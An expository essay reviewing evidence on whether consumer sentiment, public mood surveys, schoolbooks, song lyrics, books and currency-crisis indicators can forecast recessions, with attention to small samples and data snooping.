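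The economists scaled the results to a 1% fall in the expectations index. Half of the fall in confidence remained after eight months. Industrial production reached its lowest point after about seven months. Unemployment peaked after 13 to 16 months, and spending on both durable and everyday goods dropped. Productivity hardly reacted, so people were probably not responding to news about technology. When the economists shuffled the deaths randomly across months, the effects disappeared.

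Mood shocks had fairly large effects, accounting for up to 20–25% of the unpredictable variation in industrial production six months to a year ahead. For unemployment, the share was above 20% at most horizons and reached 30% at ten months. These are upper bounds, so the true shares could be considerably smaller.

By the same calculation, mood shocks explained around 20% of the unpredictable variation in confidence itself at most horizons, and no more than 30% at short ones. So even on the evidence most favourable to Katona, at least 70% of the unpredictable variation in the expectations index comes from something else. A fall in the index could reflect a mood that will damage the economy, but it is more likely to be a reaction to events.

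The method uses only 21 shootings, although leaving out any one of them barely changed the estimated path of confidence. The shootings are also only a moderately strong predictor of confidence. The F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, was 11.0 or 14.7 depending on the version, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. When the sample runs to 2018, the F-statistic in the stricter version falls to 2.8, which is too low to be reliable. Lagerborg and colleagues think that shootings became so frequent that they stopped working as a shock.

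A second doubt is whether shootings harm the economy only through confidence. *On the Economic Consequences of Mass Shootings* (Brodeur and Yousaf, 2022) found that shootings damage the economies of the counties where they happen. Residents became more pessimistic about their finances and local business, which fits the mood explanation, but their mental health also got worse, and people too distressed to work reduce output whatever they think about the economy. The damage to a single county is too small to move national unemployment, however, so this objection probably weakens the result without overturning it. Pappa's *Mass shootings, sentiment, and the business cycle* also supports the link to confidence, reporting that expectations fell among people living in the county of a shooting compared with people elsewhere.

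Liaqat and Hussain (2026), in *News shocks, consumer confidence and business cycles*, used a broader set of major non-economic news events in the United States from 1969 to 2022, with opinion polls taken around each one. Surprise improvements in confidence led to strong and lasting gains in output and employment. Their sample includes the Great Recession, which Lagerborg and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

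Accounts of particular recessions are less helpful. Sablik recalls Robert Shiller's argument that the 2001 recession ended two months after the September 11 attacks partly because Americans resolved to carry on as normal. Lagerborg and colleagues see a sustained run of negative confidence shocks in the same months. Both accounts give mood an important role, but they disagree about whether it helped or hurt the economy.

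### Does sentiment improve forecasts of spending?

The evidence on mood shows that confidence can affect the economy. Economists have spent more than thirty years on the separate question of whether the published index helps forecasters.

Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox set out the standard test in 1994. On its own, past sentiment explained about 14% of the variation in the growth of US consumer spending. Once they included past spending and income, sentiment added only about 3 percentage points. Lagerborg and colleagues later cited this result as evidence that sentiment has predictive power after controlling for income, while the Kansas City Fed cited it as evidence that sentiment adds little. Both descriptions are fair, because the effect was small but statistically detectable.

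In 1995 John Matsusaka and Argia Sbordone got a more favourable result for total output. They found that sentiment helped to predict it, and attributed between 13% and 26% of its unexpected variation to sentiment. These shares are larger than the 3 points for spending, but the two measures are not directly comparable. The 3 points are the improvement over a forecast that already uses the ordinary data, whereas the shares depend on how much of the joint movement in sentiment and output the model attributes to sentiment.

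The choice of survey also mattered. Bram and Ludvigson (1998) compared the Michigan and Conference Board indexes. The Conference Board's measures helped explain four of the five categories of spending they studied, even after they controlled for other indicators, while Michigan's helped much less. But economists at the Kansas City Fed point out that this advantage came mostly from the 1980s and had faded by 1996, when the data end. The result may therefore depend on only one or two recessions.

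Ludvigson's review, *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (2004), concluded that the surveys contain some information about future spending, but that much of it is also in other economic and financial indicators. The surveys added only modest information beyond those indicators. In *Why Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Household Spending?* (2003), two Richmond Fed economists argued that earlier results had exaggerated the independent role of sentiment because they left out expected changes in income and interest rates. With those included, sentiment seemed to indicate near-term conditions rather than drive spending independently.

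Most of these tests used revised data. Croushore (2004), in *Do Consumer Confidence Indexes Help Forecast Consumer Spending in Real Time?*, used real-time data and found that the confidence indexes were of no significant value and in some cases made the forecasts worse. This was so even though a real-time test might have favoured the surveys, since their results hardly ever change after publication.

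The Kansas City Fed's José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols ran the test again in May 2025, when sentiment had fallen for several months but spending had not. They forecast spending growth from past spending and labour income alone, using a model fitted to data from 1967 to 2019. They made six more forecasts, each adding a different measure of sentiment from Michigan, the Conference Board or both, and averaged them. Over the past thirty years the forecasts with and without sentiment were nearly the same. For the next two quarters of 2025 they differed by less than half a percentage point, and neither showed a sharp fall in spending. That month Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had described the link between sentiment and spending as "not a strong link at all".

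Mustre-del-Río and Nichols got the same result for forecasts four quarters ahead, which give sentiment more room to help than forecasts for the next quarter. They measured growth over a full year, so three of the four quarters are already known in a next-quarter forecast, while none are known in a forecast four quarters ahead. Most of the thirty years also fall inside the period that they used to fit the models. That normally favors the model with more variables, but here the extra variables made no visible difference.

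A better defence of the surveys is that these tests score every quarter equally. Most quarters are uneventful, and in those the previous quarter's spending is an excellent predictor. Sentiment might matter only when something large has happened. *The Usefulness of Consumer Confidence Indexes in the United States*, a Bank of Canada paper, tested this with a model in which only large swings in confidence could affect spending. It concluded that forecasters should take confidence into account, particularly in times of high economic or political uncertainty. This is plausible, but there have been few such times, so a model that lets sentiment matter only then is estimated from very few cases. Treating a ten-point drop in an expectations index as a recession alarm has the same problem.

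The other defence goes back to Katona's point about purchases that people can postpone. Total spending includes rent, food and electricity, so the effect of mood should be easier to see in housing. *Consumer confidence and household investment* (2026) reports that confidence leads household investment by two quarters and housing starts by one. Economists have long known that household investment tends to turn before the rest of the US economy, so a survey that turns earlier still could be useful. But a forecaster would want to see whether confidence still helps once building permits and mortgage rates are in the model.

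### Hopes and fears in Germany

The most striking claim for any household survey is based on a single question asked in Germany. At the end of each year since 1949, the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, has asked people whether they look to the new year with hopes or with fears. They can also answer that they are sceptical or undecided. The question doesn't mention the economy. IMAS International (2025), an Austrian pollster that asks a similar question, describes the German sample as about 1,200 people aged 16 or over, interviewed in person.

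Karl Steinbuch, a German computing pioneer, pointed out that the share of hopeful answers seemed to rise and fall with economic growth in the following year. He and Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, the founder of Allensbach, each published on the subject in 1980. In *The Public as Prophet*, Noelle-Neumann (1989) still called the connection "as yet inexplicable". She presented it as legitimate science to start with a puzzling observation and then look for a theory.

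That is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but Allensbach had asked Germans thousands of questions by then, so the answers to some were bound to match the growth rate by chance. Only data from after 1980 can test the pattern.

In 1982 the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner made the comparison more formal. He turned the Allensbach answers into predictions of real growth for each year from 1969 to 1981 and compared them with the forecasts of two expert groups, the German Council of Economic Experts and a consortium of five research institutes. All three sets of predictions were unbiased, meaning their errors averaged about zero, and none repeated its errors from one year to the next. A harder test, which compared the Allensbach predictions with the other forecasts, found no sign that they had left out information the experts had used.

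This is impressive for one vague question, but Kirchgässner constructed the predictions after the fact, while the experts had to publish theirs in advance. Somebody has to decide how much growth a 50% share of hopeful answers stands for, and it is much easier to choose well when the growth figures are already known. The comparison also covered only 13 years, and German output clearly fell in just one of them, 1975.

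Bruttel (2013), in *Bevölkerungsstimmung als Indikator für das Wirtschaftswachstum* ("public mood as an indicator of economic growth"), extended the comparison by three decades. He reported that the New Year's question, or forecasts derived from it, followed actual growth closely, and in part correlated with it more closely than the forecasts of the same two expert groups. This is better evidence than Kirchgässner's, because most of the additional years came after the claim was public. "In part" presumably means that the experts did better in some of the comparisons. Correlation also ignores errors of level, so a forecast that was exactly two points too high every year would still correlate perfectly with growth.

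The experts were also at a disadvantage because they forecast earlier. The institutes publish their joint forecast in the autumn and the council publishes its report in November, while Allensbach asks its question at the end of the year. In a year like 2008, when the world economy was deteriorating by the week, a few extra weeks made a big difference.

By the time of Bruttel's article, Allensbach had more than sixty annual readings, but German output had fallen in only six downturns (1967, 1975, 1982, 1993, 2002–03 and 2009). The rest of the correlation comes from distinguishing good years from mediocre ones, which has some value but isn't the purpose of an early warning. Foreign data add few new cases. IMAS International found a correlation of 0.72 between the German and Austrian moods since 1972, so the two mostly rise and fall together.

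The German downturn of 2002 shows that even a successful forecast can be hard to interpret. DW's *Angst Dominates German Sentiments* (2001) reported that the share of optimists had dropped from 56% at the end of 2000 to 42% at the end of 2001. Output then stagnated or shrank for two years, so the drop was a good warning. But after the September 11 attacks, terrorism on German soil had replaced unemployment as Germans' main worry, and fear of a world war was at its highest since the 1950s. Either that gloom helped weaken the economy, as the mood explanation holds, or it preceded the downturn by coincidence.

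The 2020 recession is not evidence for or against the question's value as a forecast. German output fell by about 4% that year because of the pandemic, which people answering in late 2019 could not have foreseen, so a pessimistic answer would have been right only by luck.

Germany's stagnation after 2022 is a fairer test, and the result is mixed. IMAS International describes the mood in Germany and Austria as markedly cooler in the 2020s than before, and attributes this to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, inflation and then the weak economy. At the end of 2024 only 34% of Germans were hopeful about the coming year, compared with 56% at the end of 2000. The economy shrank in 2023 and 2024 and barely grew in 2025, so the pessimists were broadly right. For 2025 they may even have done better than the research institutes, which had forecast growth of 0.8% in autumn 2024.

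Public pessimism about 2023 added less to what forecasters already knew. The Local reported that 64% of Germans were fearful about that year in a poll for a Hamburg foundation, more than twice the share ten years earlier. By then an energy crisis had been in the headlines for months, and the research institutes were already forecasting that output would fall by 0.4%.

The same foundation's later figures raise another difficulty. *Wie blicken die Bürger auf das Jahr 2026?* (Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, 2025) reports that 60% of Germans were anxious about the coming year, up from 45% in 2015. That change is at least in the expected direction. But 80% expected Germany's economic problems to get worse in 2026, and at the end of 2015, 79% had expected the same for 2016, when the economy grew by more than 2%.

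## Schoolbooks, songs and novels as measures of national mood, from 1961

Household surveys began in 1946. Researchers have used schoolbooks, songs and novels to estimate the mood of earlier periods, and of places that pollsters did not reach. This method, called content analysis, turns texts into numbers that they can compare with economic statistics.

The researcher first chooses texts by a rule that ignores their content, such as taking every song in the weekly top ten. Coding rules then define, for example, a pessimistic line. Two or more people apply the rules separately to the same texts, and if their scores differ much, the rules are too vague. Once the coders agree, the researcher adds up the scores for each year or country. Software now does most of this work, often by looking up each word in a list of emotional words.

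Agreement between coders shows only that the rules are clear. *The Achieving Society* (McClelland, 1961) describes a case in which clear rules probably led to the wrong classification. In a folk tale of the Ashanti of West Africa, the spider Ananse beats an elephant in a head-butting contest by cheating. The tale is plainly about competition, but it didn't count as a story about achievement because the teller never states that Ananse wanted to win or was pleased that he had.

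### Achievement in children's schoolbooks

David McClelland, an American psychologist, thought that economies grow faster where people have a strong "need for achievement", a desire to do things better and more efficiently. He measured a country's need for achievement from the stories in its schoolbooks for second- to fourth-grade children. Most children in a country read the same few books, and the stories express values plainly. McClelland agreed with Margaret Mead that a culture must put its values to children in simple terms.

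He collected 21 stories from each of 23 countries for the 1920s and from each of 40 countries for the years around 1950. His assistants had them translated and gave the characters and towns standard English names so the coders couldn't tell where a story came from. When two coders scored the same batches of 30 stories, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.98.

A story about achievement earned two points, plus one for each further element, such as a stated wish to succeed or an obstacle to overcome. A doubtful story earned one point and an unrelated story none. If a country had ten achievement stories with two extra elements each, three doubtful stories and eight unrelated ones, its total would be 43 points, or 2.05 per story, close to the average for 1950.

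Twenty-one stories is a small sample. The American stories of around 1950 averaged 2.24 points, but they varied so much that the margin of error was just over one point either way. Most of the other countries' scores fell inside that range. McClelland could reply that random error normally hides a relationship rather than creating one, so a correlation found despite it should be taken more seriously.

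For growth, he used Colin Clark's estimates of real income per head and, as his preferred measure, the electricity that each country produced. Every country counted electricity in kilowatt-hours, which avoided the problem of comparing currencies. Countries that already produced a lot of electricity also added the most, so he calculated how much each country should have gained from its starting level:

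expected gain by 1950 = 147 + 1.01 × kilowatt-hours per head in 1929

Denmark produced 158 kilowatt-hours per head in 1929, so its expected gain was 307. It gained 360, which counted as fast growth. Portugal started at 36 and gained 74, compared with an expected gain of 183. The correlations below relate each country's schoolbook score to how far its gain was above or below the expected one. David Winter, a colleague, added the last row after the book came out.

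| Date of schoolbooks | Measure of growth | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Income, 1925–50 | 22 | 0.25 |
| 1920s | Electricity, 1929–50 | 22 | 0.53 |
| Around 1950 | Electricity, 1929–50 | 22 | 0.03 |
| Around 1950 | Electricity, 1952–58 | 39 | 0.43 |
| Around 1950 | Electricity, 1950–67 | 40 | 0.39 |

This is a better record than most cultural indicators have. McClelland found the pattern in one period and again in a later one, with many more countries. The countries that scored high in the 1920s were mostly not the ones that scored high in 1950, so the later test wasn't a repeat of the earlier one. The correlation of only 0.03 between the 1950 scores and growth over the previous two decades also suggests that growth did not put the achievement themes into schoolbooks.

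However, the result depends on using electricity as the measure. The correlation with income was only 0.25, which is too weak to rule out chance. Electricity output also partly reflects which industries a country has. In 1950 Norway produced about twice as much electricity per head as the United States, largely because it made so much paper and aluminium.

The Second World War also complicates the comparison, because countries with low scores in the 1920s, such as Belgium, France and the Netherlands, suffered much more damage than countries with high scores, such as Australia, Canada and Sweden. Adjusting for the damage reduced the correlation from 0.53 to 0.37. McClelland thought this adjustment too harsh, because a motivated country would recover faster. He even suggested that a Germany with a greater need for achievement might have stayed out of the war. By that reasoning, he could count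 almost any disaster as evidence for his theory.

McClelland also had groups of students write stories, which he scored by similar rules, but the results didn't match the schoolbook scores from the same countries. Across seven groups in six countries, the correlation was −0.10. He suggested that schoolbooks might reflect a nation's public aspirations rather than the motives of individuals. That could be right, but his theory was that growth comes from motivated individuals starting businesses.

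In a new introduction to the 1976 reprint, McClelland accepted that he should have tested the score alongside other causes of growth, and called this one of the book's biggest weaknesses. He cited a thesis by Kenneth Southwood, which had data on 22 other characteristics of the 1950 countries, including schooling, population and political competition. The score still helped to explain growth when Southwood combined it with the four characteristics that mattered most. Beugelsdijk and Smeets estimated the relationship again in *Entrepreneurial Culture and Economic Growth* (2008), using the models that economists generally accept for comparing national growth rates, and found no support for McClelland. These models typically include starting income, investment and schooling, so a schoolbook score that is merely correlated with those factors will not improve their explanation of growth.

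Even if McClelland was right, his score was not useful as a recession warning. The American schoolbooks of the 1920s scored above average, and the worst depression in the country's history followed. McClelland found only a weak relationship for 1929 to 1939, partly because of the American slump, and said that people should not expect the score to predict short-term fluctuations.

McClelland's most successful forecast contradicted the schoolbook scores. Japanese schoolbooks from around 1950 scored well below average, but schoolboys in Osaka scored very high on stories they wrote themselves. McClelland relied on the boys' scores and predicted that Japan would be growing faster than expected by about 1970. The Japanese economy grew by roughly 10% a year in the 1960s, far faster than Argentina's, although Argentina's schoolbooks had the second-highest score in the sample.

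### Pessimistic songs and recessions

The claim that hit songs can predict recessions comes from Zullow (1991), *Pessimistic rumination in popular songs and newsmagazines*. Rumination is the psychologists' term for dwelling on bad events. The article's full title describes a causal chain in which songs and magazines become gloomier, consumers lose optimism and then spend less, which brings on a recession.

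The Los Angeles Times' *When Times Turn Flat* reported in 1992 that a theory by Harold Zullow, a research fellow at Columbia University, was attracting wide attention and treated songs as an exceptionally accurate predictor of the economy. The theory was based on about 40 years of hit lyrics. He could have tested it on at most eight US recessions, because no more than that began in the 40 years before his article appeared.

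The chain has a weakness regardless of his data. Suppose each of its three links is a correlation of 0.5, which would be strong for this kind of research, and songs have no other connection to the economy. The correlation between songs and recessions is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so songs would explain less than 2% of the variation in the economy. The link from optimism to spending is probably weaker than 0.5, since consumer surveys add little to forecasts of spending. A much stronger relationship between songs and recessions would have to come from something outside the chain, or from chance.

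If the chain is correct, songs can at most give a forecaster the same information about spending as the consumer surveys, only sooner. A fair test would therefore check whether lyrics turn early enough, and reliably enough, to be worth following when the Michigan index comes out every month.

The Los Angeles Times jokingly proposed, as a rival to Zullow's theory, that recessions begin when a lousy song reaches number one. It had an example for each of the five recessions from 1969 to 1990, including Air Supply's "The One That You Love" in July 1981. For 1990 the columnist couldn't settle on a single and used a New Kids on the Block album. The joke illustrates data snooping, because the rule catches all five recessions but nobody counted the lousy songs that reached number one during expansions.

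### The songs before 2001, 2008 and 2020

Other researchers have since studied the songs around all three later recessions, using different methods from Zullow's. The hits before the 2001 recession seem to have been cheerful. Live Science's *As Economy Improves, Music May Get More Upbeat*, which draws on the psychologist Terry Pettijohn's work, describes upbeat dance songs such as Santana's "Smooth" and Destiny's Child's "Independent Women Part I" as "all the rage" in 1999 and 2000. The biggest song of 2001 was a plaintive love song, but the recession had begun by then. A few famous songs are weak evidence, and Zullow's score for the whole chart might have given a different result.

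*Popular Music, Sentiment, and Noise Trading* (Kaivanto and Zhang, 2019) built an index from the sound and lyrics of chart songs in the United States and Britain from 2000 to 2016. The index rose after 2002 and turned down with the 2008 financial crisis. It changed direction later than the Baker-Wurgler index, a standard gauge of investors' mood built from market data such as the number of companies selling shares for the first time, so it would have given forecasters a later signal.

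The pandemic recession of 2020 is as unfair a test of songs as it is of surveys, but lyrics from that period are still informative. Science Media Centre Spain's *Pop lyrics increasingly talk about stress and are more negative* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 20,000 songs from the US charts between 1973 and 2023. Negative and stress-related words became more common over that period, but the trend weakened during crises such as the pandemic. If lyrics become less gloomy during crises, an index of their gloom will fall when forecasters need it to stay high.

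Long-term trends are a problem for any index of this kind. Lior Shamir, a computer scientist, scored the lyrics of more than 6,000 hits from 1951 to 2016 and found that they had gradually become angrier, sadder and more fearful, according to Inside Science's *Popular Music is Getting Sadder and Angrier, New Study Finds*. Lyrics would probably have exceeded a warning threshold set at the 1960s level of gloom for most of the time since. Researchers can subtract the trend in many ways, and with so few recessions to test against, it is easy to pick a method that fits by chance.

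### Books and films look backwards

The evidence that culture follows the economy is better than the evidence that it leads, although it has some of the same weaknesses. *Books Average Previous Decade of Economic Misery* (Bentley, Acerbi and colleagues, 2014) used Google's word counts from more than eight million books. For each year from 1900 to 2000, it measured how far the frequencies of sadness words and joy words were from their averages for the century, then subtracted the joy score from the sadness score to get "literary misery". If sadness words were one standard deviation above average and joy words half a standard deviation below, literary misery was 1.5.

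They compared this with the economic misery index, which adds the unemployment rate to the inflation rate. The best match was with average economic misery over the 11 years up to and including the year of publication, with a correlation of 0.79 from 1929 to 2000. Alex Bentley told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Book's Vocabulary Is Different If It Was Written During Hard Economic Times*, that the literary series "looked like Western economic history, but just shifted forward by a decade". The researchers suggest that people form strong memories when young and write books later. The Great Depression of the 1930s, for example, would have affected the books of the 1940s.

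The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an 11-year average changes slowly and 72 years contain only six or seven separate 11-year stretches. The literary series rises and falls over about 42 years, so the period covers fewer than two cycles. Two slow series with only a couple of peaks each can match closely by chance, particularly when the researchers try every averaging period up to 25 years and report the best.

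The result also varied with the choice of books and word lists. The correlation was 0.65 for American books alone and 0.46 for British ones, and it fell as low as 0.31 with a different word list. For fiction alone there was no significant correlation.

Bentley's co-author Paul Ormerod, an economist, said in the University of Bristol's *Literary mood reflects the economic mood of past 10 years, study finds* that the team had worried the correlation was spurious until it found nearly the same result in German books. The German result makes that less likely, because it comes from another language and economy. But Germany and the United States both went through the Depression and the oil shocks of the 1970s, so the test wasn't fully independent.

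Films seem to lag as well. Reiter, Lamm and Martins (2025), in *From Singing in the Rain to Tears in the Rain*, scored 5,948 film scripts from 1950 to 2000. Scripts became more pessimistic between 1967 and 1982, the period known as New Hollywood, after income growth had slowed. Like the books, the scripts would have shown a forecaster economic trouble that the income statistics had already recorded.

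### Do hard times make songs angrier or happier?

Songs take less time to make than books or films, so they should respond faster to economic conditions. *Unemployment Rate Predicts Anger in Popular Music Lyrics* (Qiu, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten biggest songs of each year in the United States and Germany from 1980 to 2017 and found that lyrics were angrier when unemployment was higher. The title uses "predicts" only in the statistical sense, since the researchers used unemployment to explain the lyrics and didn't use lyrics to forecast unemployment.

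PsyPost's *Anger in popular song lyrics is linked to national unemployment rate* (2020) reports that unemployment was not related to sadness or anxiety in the lyrics of either country. In the American songs, the link with anger appeared only after the researchers adjusted for inflation, income, house prices and population density. One significant result is not surprising with 38 years of data, several emotions and several adjustments, but finding the link with anger in both countries makes chance a less likely explanation. One possible reason for the link is that people in a bad mood choose songs that suit it.

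A much larger study found nearly the opposite. De Lucio and Palomeque (2022), in *Music preferences as an instrument of emotional self-regulation along the business cycle*, used software to score the lyrics of 25,367 songs that reached the US Hot 100 chart between 1958 and 2019. When more people claimed unemployment insurance, lyrics were more positive and less negative, and the music sounded happier. The economists see this as a version of the lipstick effect. ArtsJournal's *Study* reports a similar result for country music, whose biggest hits over six decades were more positive in difficult times.

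The effects were small. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment claims went with a 0.3% increase in positive lyrics and a 0.9% decrease in negative ones. The effects were statistically significant partly because the economists counted 2,765 weeks, which covered only seven recessions, as separate observations. The average song in their data stayed on the chart for about 11 weeks, so each week's chart contained mostly the same songs as the week before.

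The studies measured different emotions and used different numbers of songs, so both could be right. People might want a few very angry hits and a lot of cheerful ones in the same recession. But a forecaster needs to know whether gloomier lyrics are a good or a bad sign, and the findings conflict on that. De Lucio and Palomeque also assumed that song choices don't affect the economy, so they only looked at whether songs respond to it.

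### Music and share prices

Researchers have found a clearer forward-looking signal in the stock market. Edmans, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Music sentiment and stock returns around the world*, measured national mood by the positivity of the songs people listened to. The measure didn't use lyrics, so it worked in any language. They checked that it moved with known influences on mood, including the seasons, the weather and pandemic restrictions.

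Share prices rose more in weeks when people listened to happier music, and returns were lower the following week. Edmans and colleagues attribute this to cheerful investors paying slightly too much for shares, after which prices fall back. An earlier version of their paper reports that the effect was stronger when rules against short selling (betting on a fall) made it harder for other investors to correct the mistake. This supports their explanation, because a mispricing should last longer when fewer people can trade against it.

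The reversal is also why the effect can't forecast a recession. Suppose shares are worth 100 and a week of cheerful songs pushes them to 100.1. If the songs had carried real news about future profits, the price would have stayed at 100.1 or risen further. Instead it returns to 100, which shows that the mood contained no such news. The effect is gone within a month, whereas a useful recession warning has to come several months ahead. Share prices often fall before recessions, but those declines are large and last for months.

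Kaivanto and Zhang split their music index into a part that follows ordinary economic data and a part that doesn't. A rise in the part unrelated to the data predicted lower share returns a month later, as mood did in the other study. The part that follows the data predicted higher returns further ahead. They also found that the index forecast share returns better than the Michigan sentiment index did, and at least as well as the Baker-Wurgler index in tests on periods they hadn't used to fit the model.

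In Kaivanto and Zhang's word counts, songs with more sad words also had more joyful ones, with a correlation of 0.78, probably because longer lyrics contain more words of every kind. They dealt with this by subtracting sadness from joy, since a count of sad words alone would mostly have measured the length of the lyrics.

Their longer-range result comes closest in this research to a signal about the economy, but it concerns share returns, and the sample includes only two recessions. They also split the index using economic data that included the NBER's recession dates, which come out too late for an investor to have done the same calculation in early 2008.

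## What a handful of crises can prove, 1997 to 2011

Kaivanto and Zhang had only two recessions to test their music index on, and anyone who studies a single country's business cycle has the same problem. In the 1990s, economists who studied currency crises seemed to be in a better position. In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's money, and either its value collapses or the central bank uses up its foreign reserves defending it. Dozens of these crises occurred between 1970 and 1995, far more than the number of US recessions in those years. The methods based on them were publicly tested in July 1997, when Thailand's currency collapsed and the panic spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea.

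### The signals method

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals method and applied it to hard data, but the same steps could be applied to a sentiment index or skirt lengths. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes how the method works.

To list the crises, Kaminsky and her co-authors combined the percentage fall in the currency with the percentage fall in the central bank's reserves for each country and month, weighting the two so that they varied equally. They counted a month as a crisis if the total was more than three standard deviations above its average. This definition also covers attacks that a central bank fought off by spending its reserves.

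They then chose 15 candidate indicators that economic theory suggested and that were available monthly, including exports, bank deposits, share prices and the real exchange rate, which is the currency's value after allowing for inflation at home and abroad. The threshold for each indicator is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, credit gives a signal in any month when it grows faster than in 80% of that country's months. The percentile is the same for every country, but the growth rate at that percentile differs, so a rate that is normal in one country may be a signal in another.

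A signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and as noise if none does. The score for each indicator is its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ recall

An indicator that signals equally often in quiet months and before crises has a ratio of 1 and is useless. The economists tried many percentiles for each indicator and kept the one with the lowest ratio.

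Kaminsky and colleagues wanted thresholds that balanced the risks of false signals and missed crises, but the ratio tends to favour strict ones. At its middle threshold, the invented recession indicator from the first section has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The ratio is 0.10 at the strict threshold and 0.53 at the loose one, so the method would select the strict threshold, which misses half of the pre-recession months. A government that feared a missed crisis ten times as much as a false alarm would prefer the middle threshold.

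Kaminsky added a last step, which combines the indicators into a total. Each indicator that is giving a signal is weighted by the inverse of its ratio, so one with a ratio of 0.25 counts twice as much as one with 0.50. The probability of a crisis is then the share of past months with a similar total that were followed by a crisis.

The method looked good on past data, but its results were fragile. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the work on the same 20 countries and years, they found eight useful indicators, compared with the original study's 12. They could not match 14 of its 76 crisis dates, and they found that small revisions to the published statistics could change the results a lot.

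### The forecast for 1997

Berg and Pattillo tested how well three of these models, all proposed before 1997, would have prepared a forecaster in late 1996 for the Asian crisis. They fitted each model only to data that such a forecaster could have used. For the signals method, the data ended in April 1995. The method depends on whether a crisis follows each month within 24 months, and on the eve of the Thai crisis nobody could yet know that for later months.

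They then used the signals method to estimate the probability of a crisis in 23 countries in each of the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, which makes 460 forecasts. A crisis did follow within 24 months in 122 of these cases. The results depended on how high a probability counted as an alarm:

| Alarm when probability exceeds | Alarms | False alarms | Pre-crisis months caught | Chance of a crisis after an alarm | Chance of a crisis without an alarm |
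|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 5 of 122 | 83% | 26% |
| 25% | 83 | 52 | 31 of 122 | 37% | 24% |

At the 25% cutoff the model missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of its alarms were false. The chance of a crisis after an alarm was 37%, still above the base rate of 27%. But the model's crisis probabilities for Indonesia and Thailand, where the crisis began, stayed below 17% throughout 1996. Its probabilities for Brazil and the Philippines were consistently above 30%, though neither was a crisis country by the method's definition.

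The other two models did worse. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose used annual data for more than 100 developing countries. Their forecasts for 1997 explained 11% of the variation in how far currencies fell, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% measured over the year, and no Asian country met that definition in 1997 because the currencies fell so late in the year.

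Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco tried to explain why some countries suffered more than others after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. Their equation had seven coefficients, fitted to 20 countries, and explained 69% of the variation. When it was applied to 1997, even the best of several versions explained only 5%. Tornell then published a slightly altered model that did predict which countries suffered in 1997, but he had made the changes after that year's crisis. Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder tested his new model on the crises of 1998, and it performed poorly.

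Berg and Pattillo concluded that currency crises were predictable, "but not very well". They added, "We can be confident that future papers will predict past crises."

Even the modest success they found for the signals method is probably overstated. Their significance test treated the 460 forecasts as independent. But no country could supply more than 20 of the 122 pre-crisis months, so those months may have come from as few as seven countries, several of which were caught in the same panic.

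Some economists were more hopeful. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and argued that the Asian ones were not a new kind, because they too had struck economies in distress. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Hali Edison of the Federal Reserve extended the signals method and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. Both economists wrote after it was known which Asian countries had been hit, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. After the crisis, many economists emphasised the ratio of a country's short-term foreign debt to its reserves, which none of the three earlier models had used.

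Opinion was no better a guide than hard data in 1997. Berg and Pattillo cite evidence that currency traders' expectations about exchange rates did not help predict crises. The rating agency Moody's put Thailand on a negative outlook in February 1997 but did not downgrade the other Asian crisis countries until the middle of the year or later.

### Which countries did 2008 hit?

A warning system has to predict when a crisis will come and which countries it will hit. Economists looking back at the 2008 financial crisis from 2009 had an easier task, because they knew when it had come and only had to explain why it hurt some countries more than others.

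Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried this with 107 countries. Rose had co-written one of the models that failed in 1997. The two economists measured severity from the changes in each country's GDP, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating during 2008. No single one of these measures a crisis well, so they estimated the underlying severity that best accounted for all four. The resulting ranking was mostly plausible, with Iceland, the Baltic states and Ireland near the top. But the rise in the yen made Japan seem to have escaped lightly, even though its output had plunged at the end of the year.

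To look for causes, they collected more than sixty variables dated 2006 or earlier. These covered almost everything commentators had blamed for the crisis, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices, share prices, trade deficits, foreign reserves, government debt, corruption and geography. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted its severity.

In a list of sixty variables, about three will also pass a 5% significance test by luck alone, so even the one success needs some caution. Rose and Spiegel tried again in *Cross-country causes and consequences of the crisis* (2011), using other measures of severity and other groups of countries. Richer countries and those with looser credit regulation seemed to have suffered more, but they found few clear and reliable indicators.

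They considered three explanations for the 2009 result. Each country might have had its own cause, which is hard to believe because the crises came at the same time. A global shock might have hit countries regardless of their policies or finances. Or the crisis might have started in one country, probably the United States, and spread through links that their model left out. The result shows that a long list of national statistics was not enough to explain the damage, even with the timing known. It does not show that the damage was random, because a study that measured the links between countries might have done better.

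Governments drew a different lesson. As Rose and Spiegel record, European Union leaders declared in November 2008 that an early-warning system "must be established". In April 2009 the G20 countries asked the International Monetary Fund to help provide early warnings.

### Six out of six

If an indicator gave a warning before each of the last six US recessions, the strength of that evidence depends on how many other indicators people tried first.

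An indicator that has no connection to the economy but is "on" 30% of the time has a 0.3 chance of being on before any particular recession. Its chance of being on before all six is 0.3⁶, or 0.0007, which is about one in 1,400. If someone named an indicator that is on this often in advance, and it was then on before six recessions in a row, luck would be a poor explanation.

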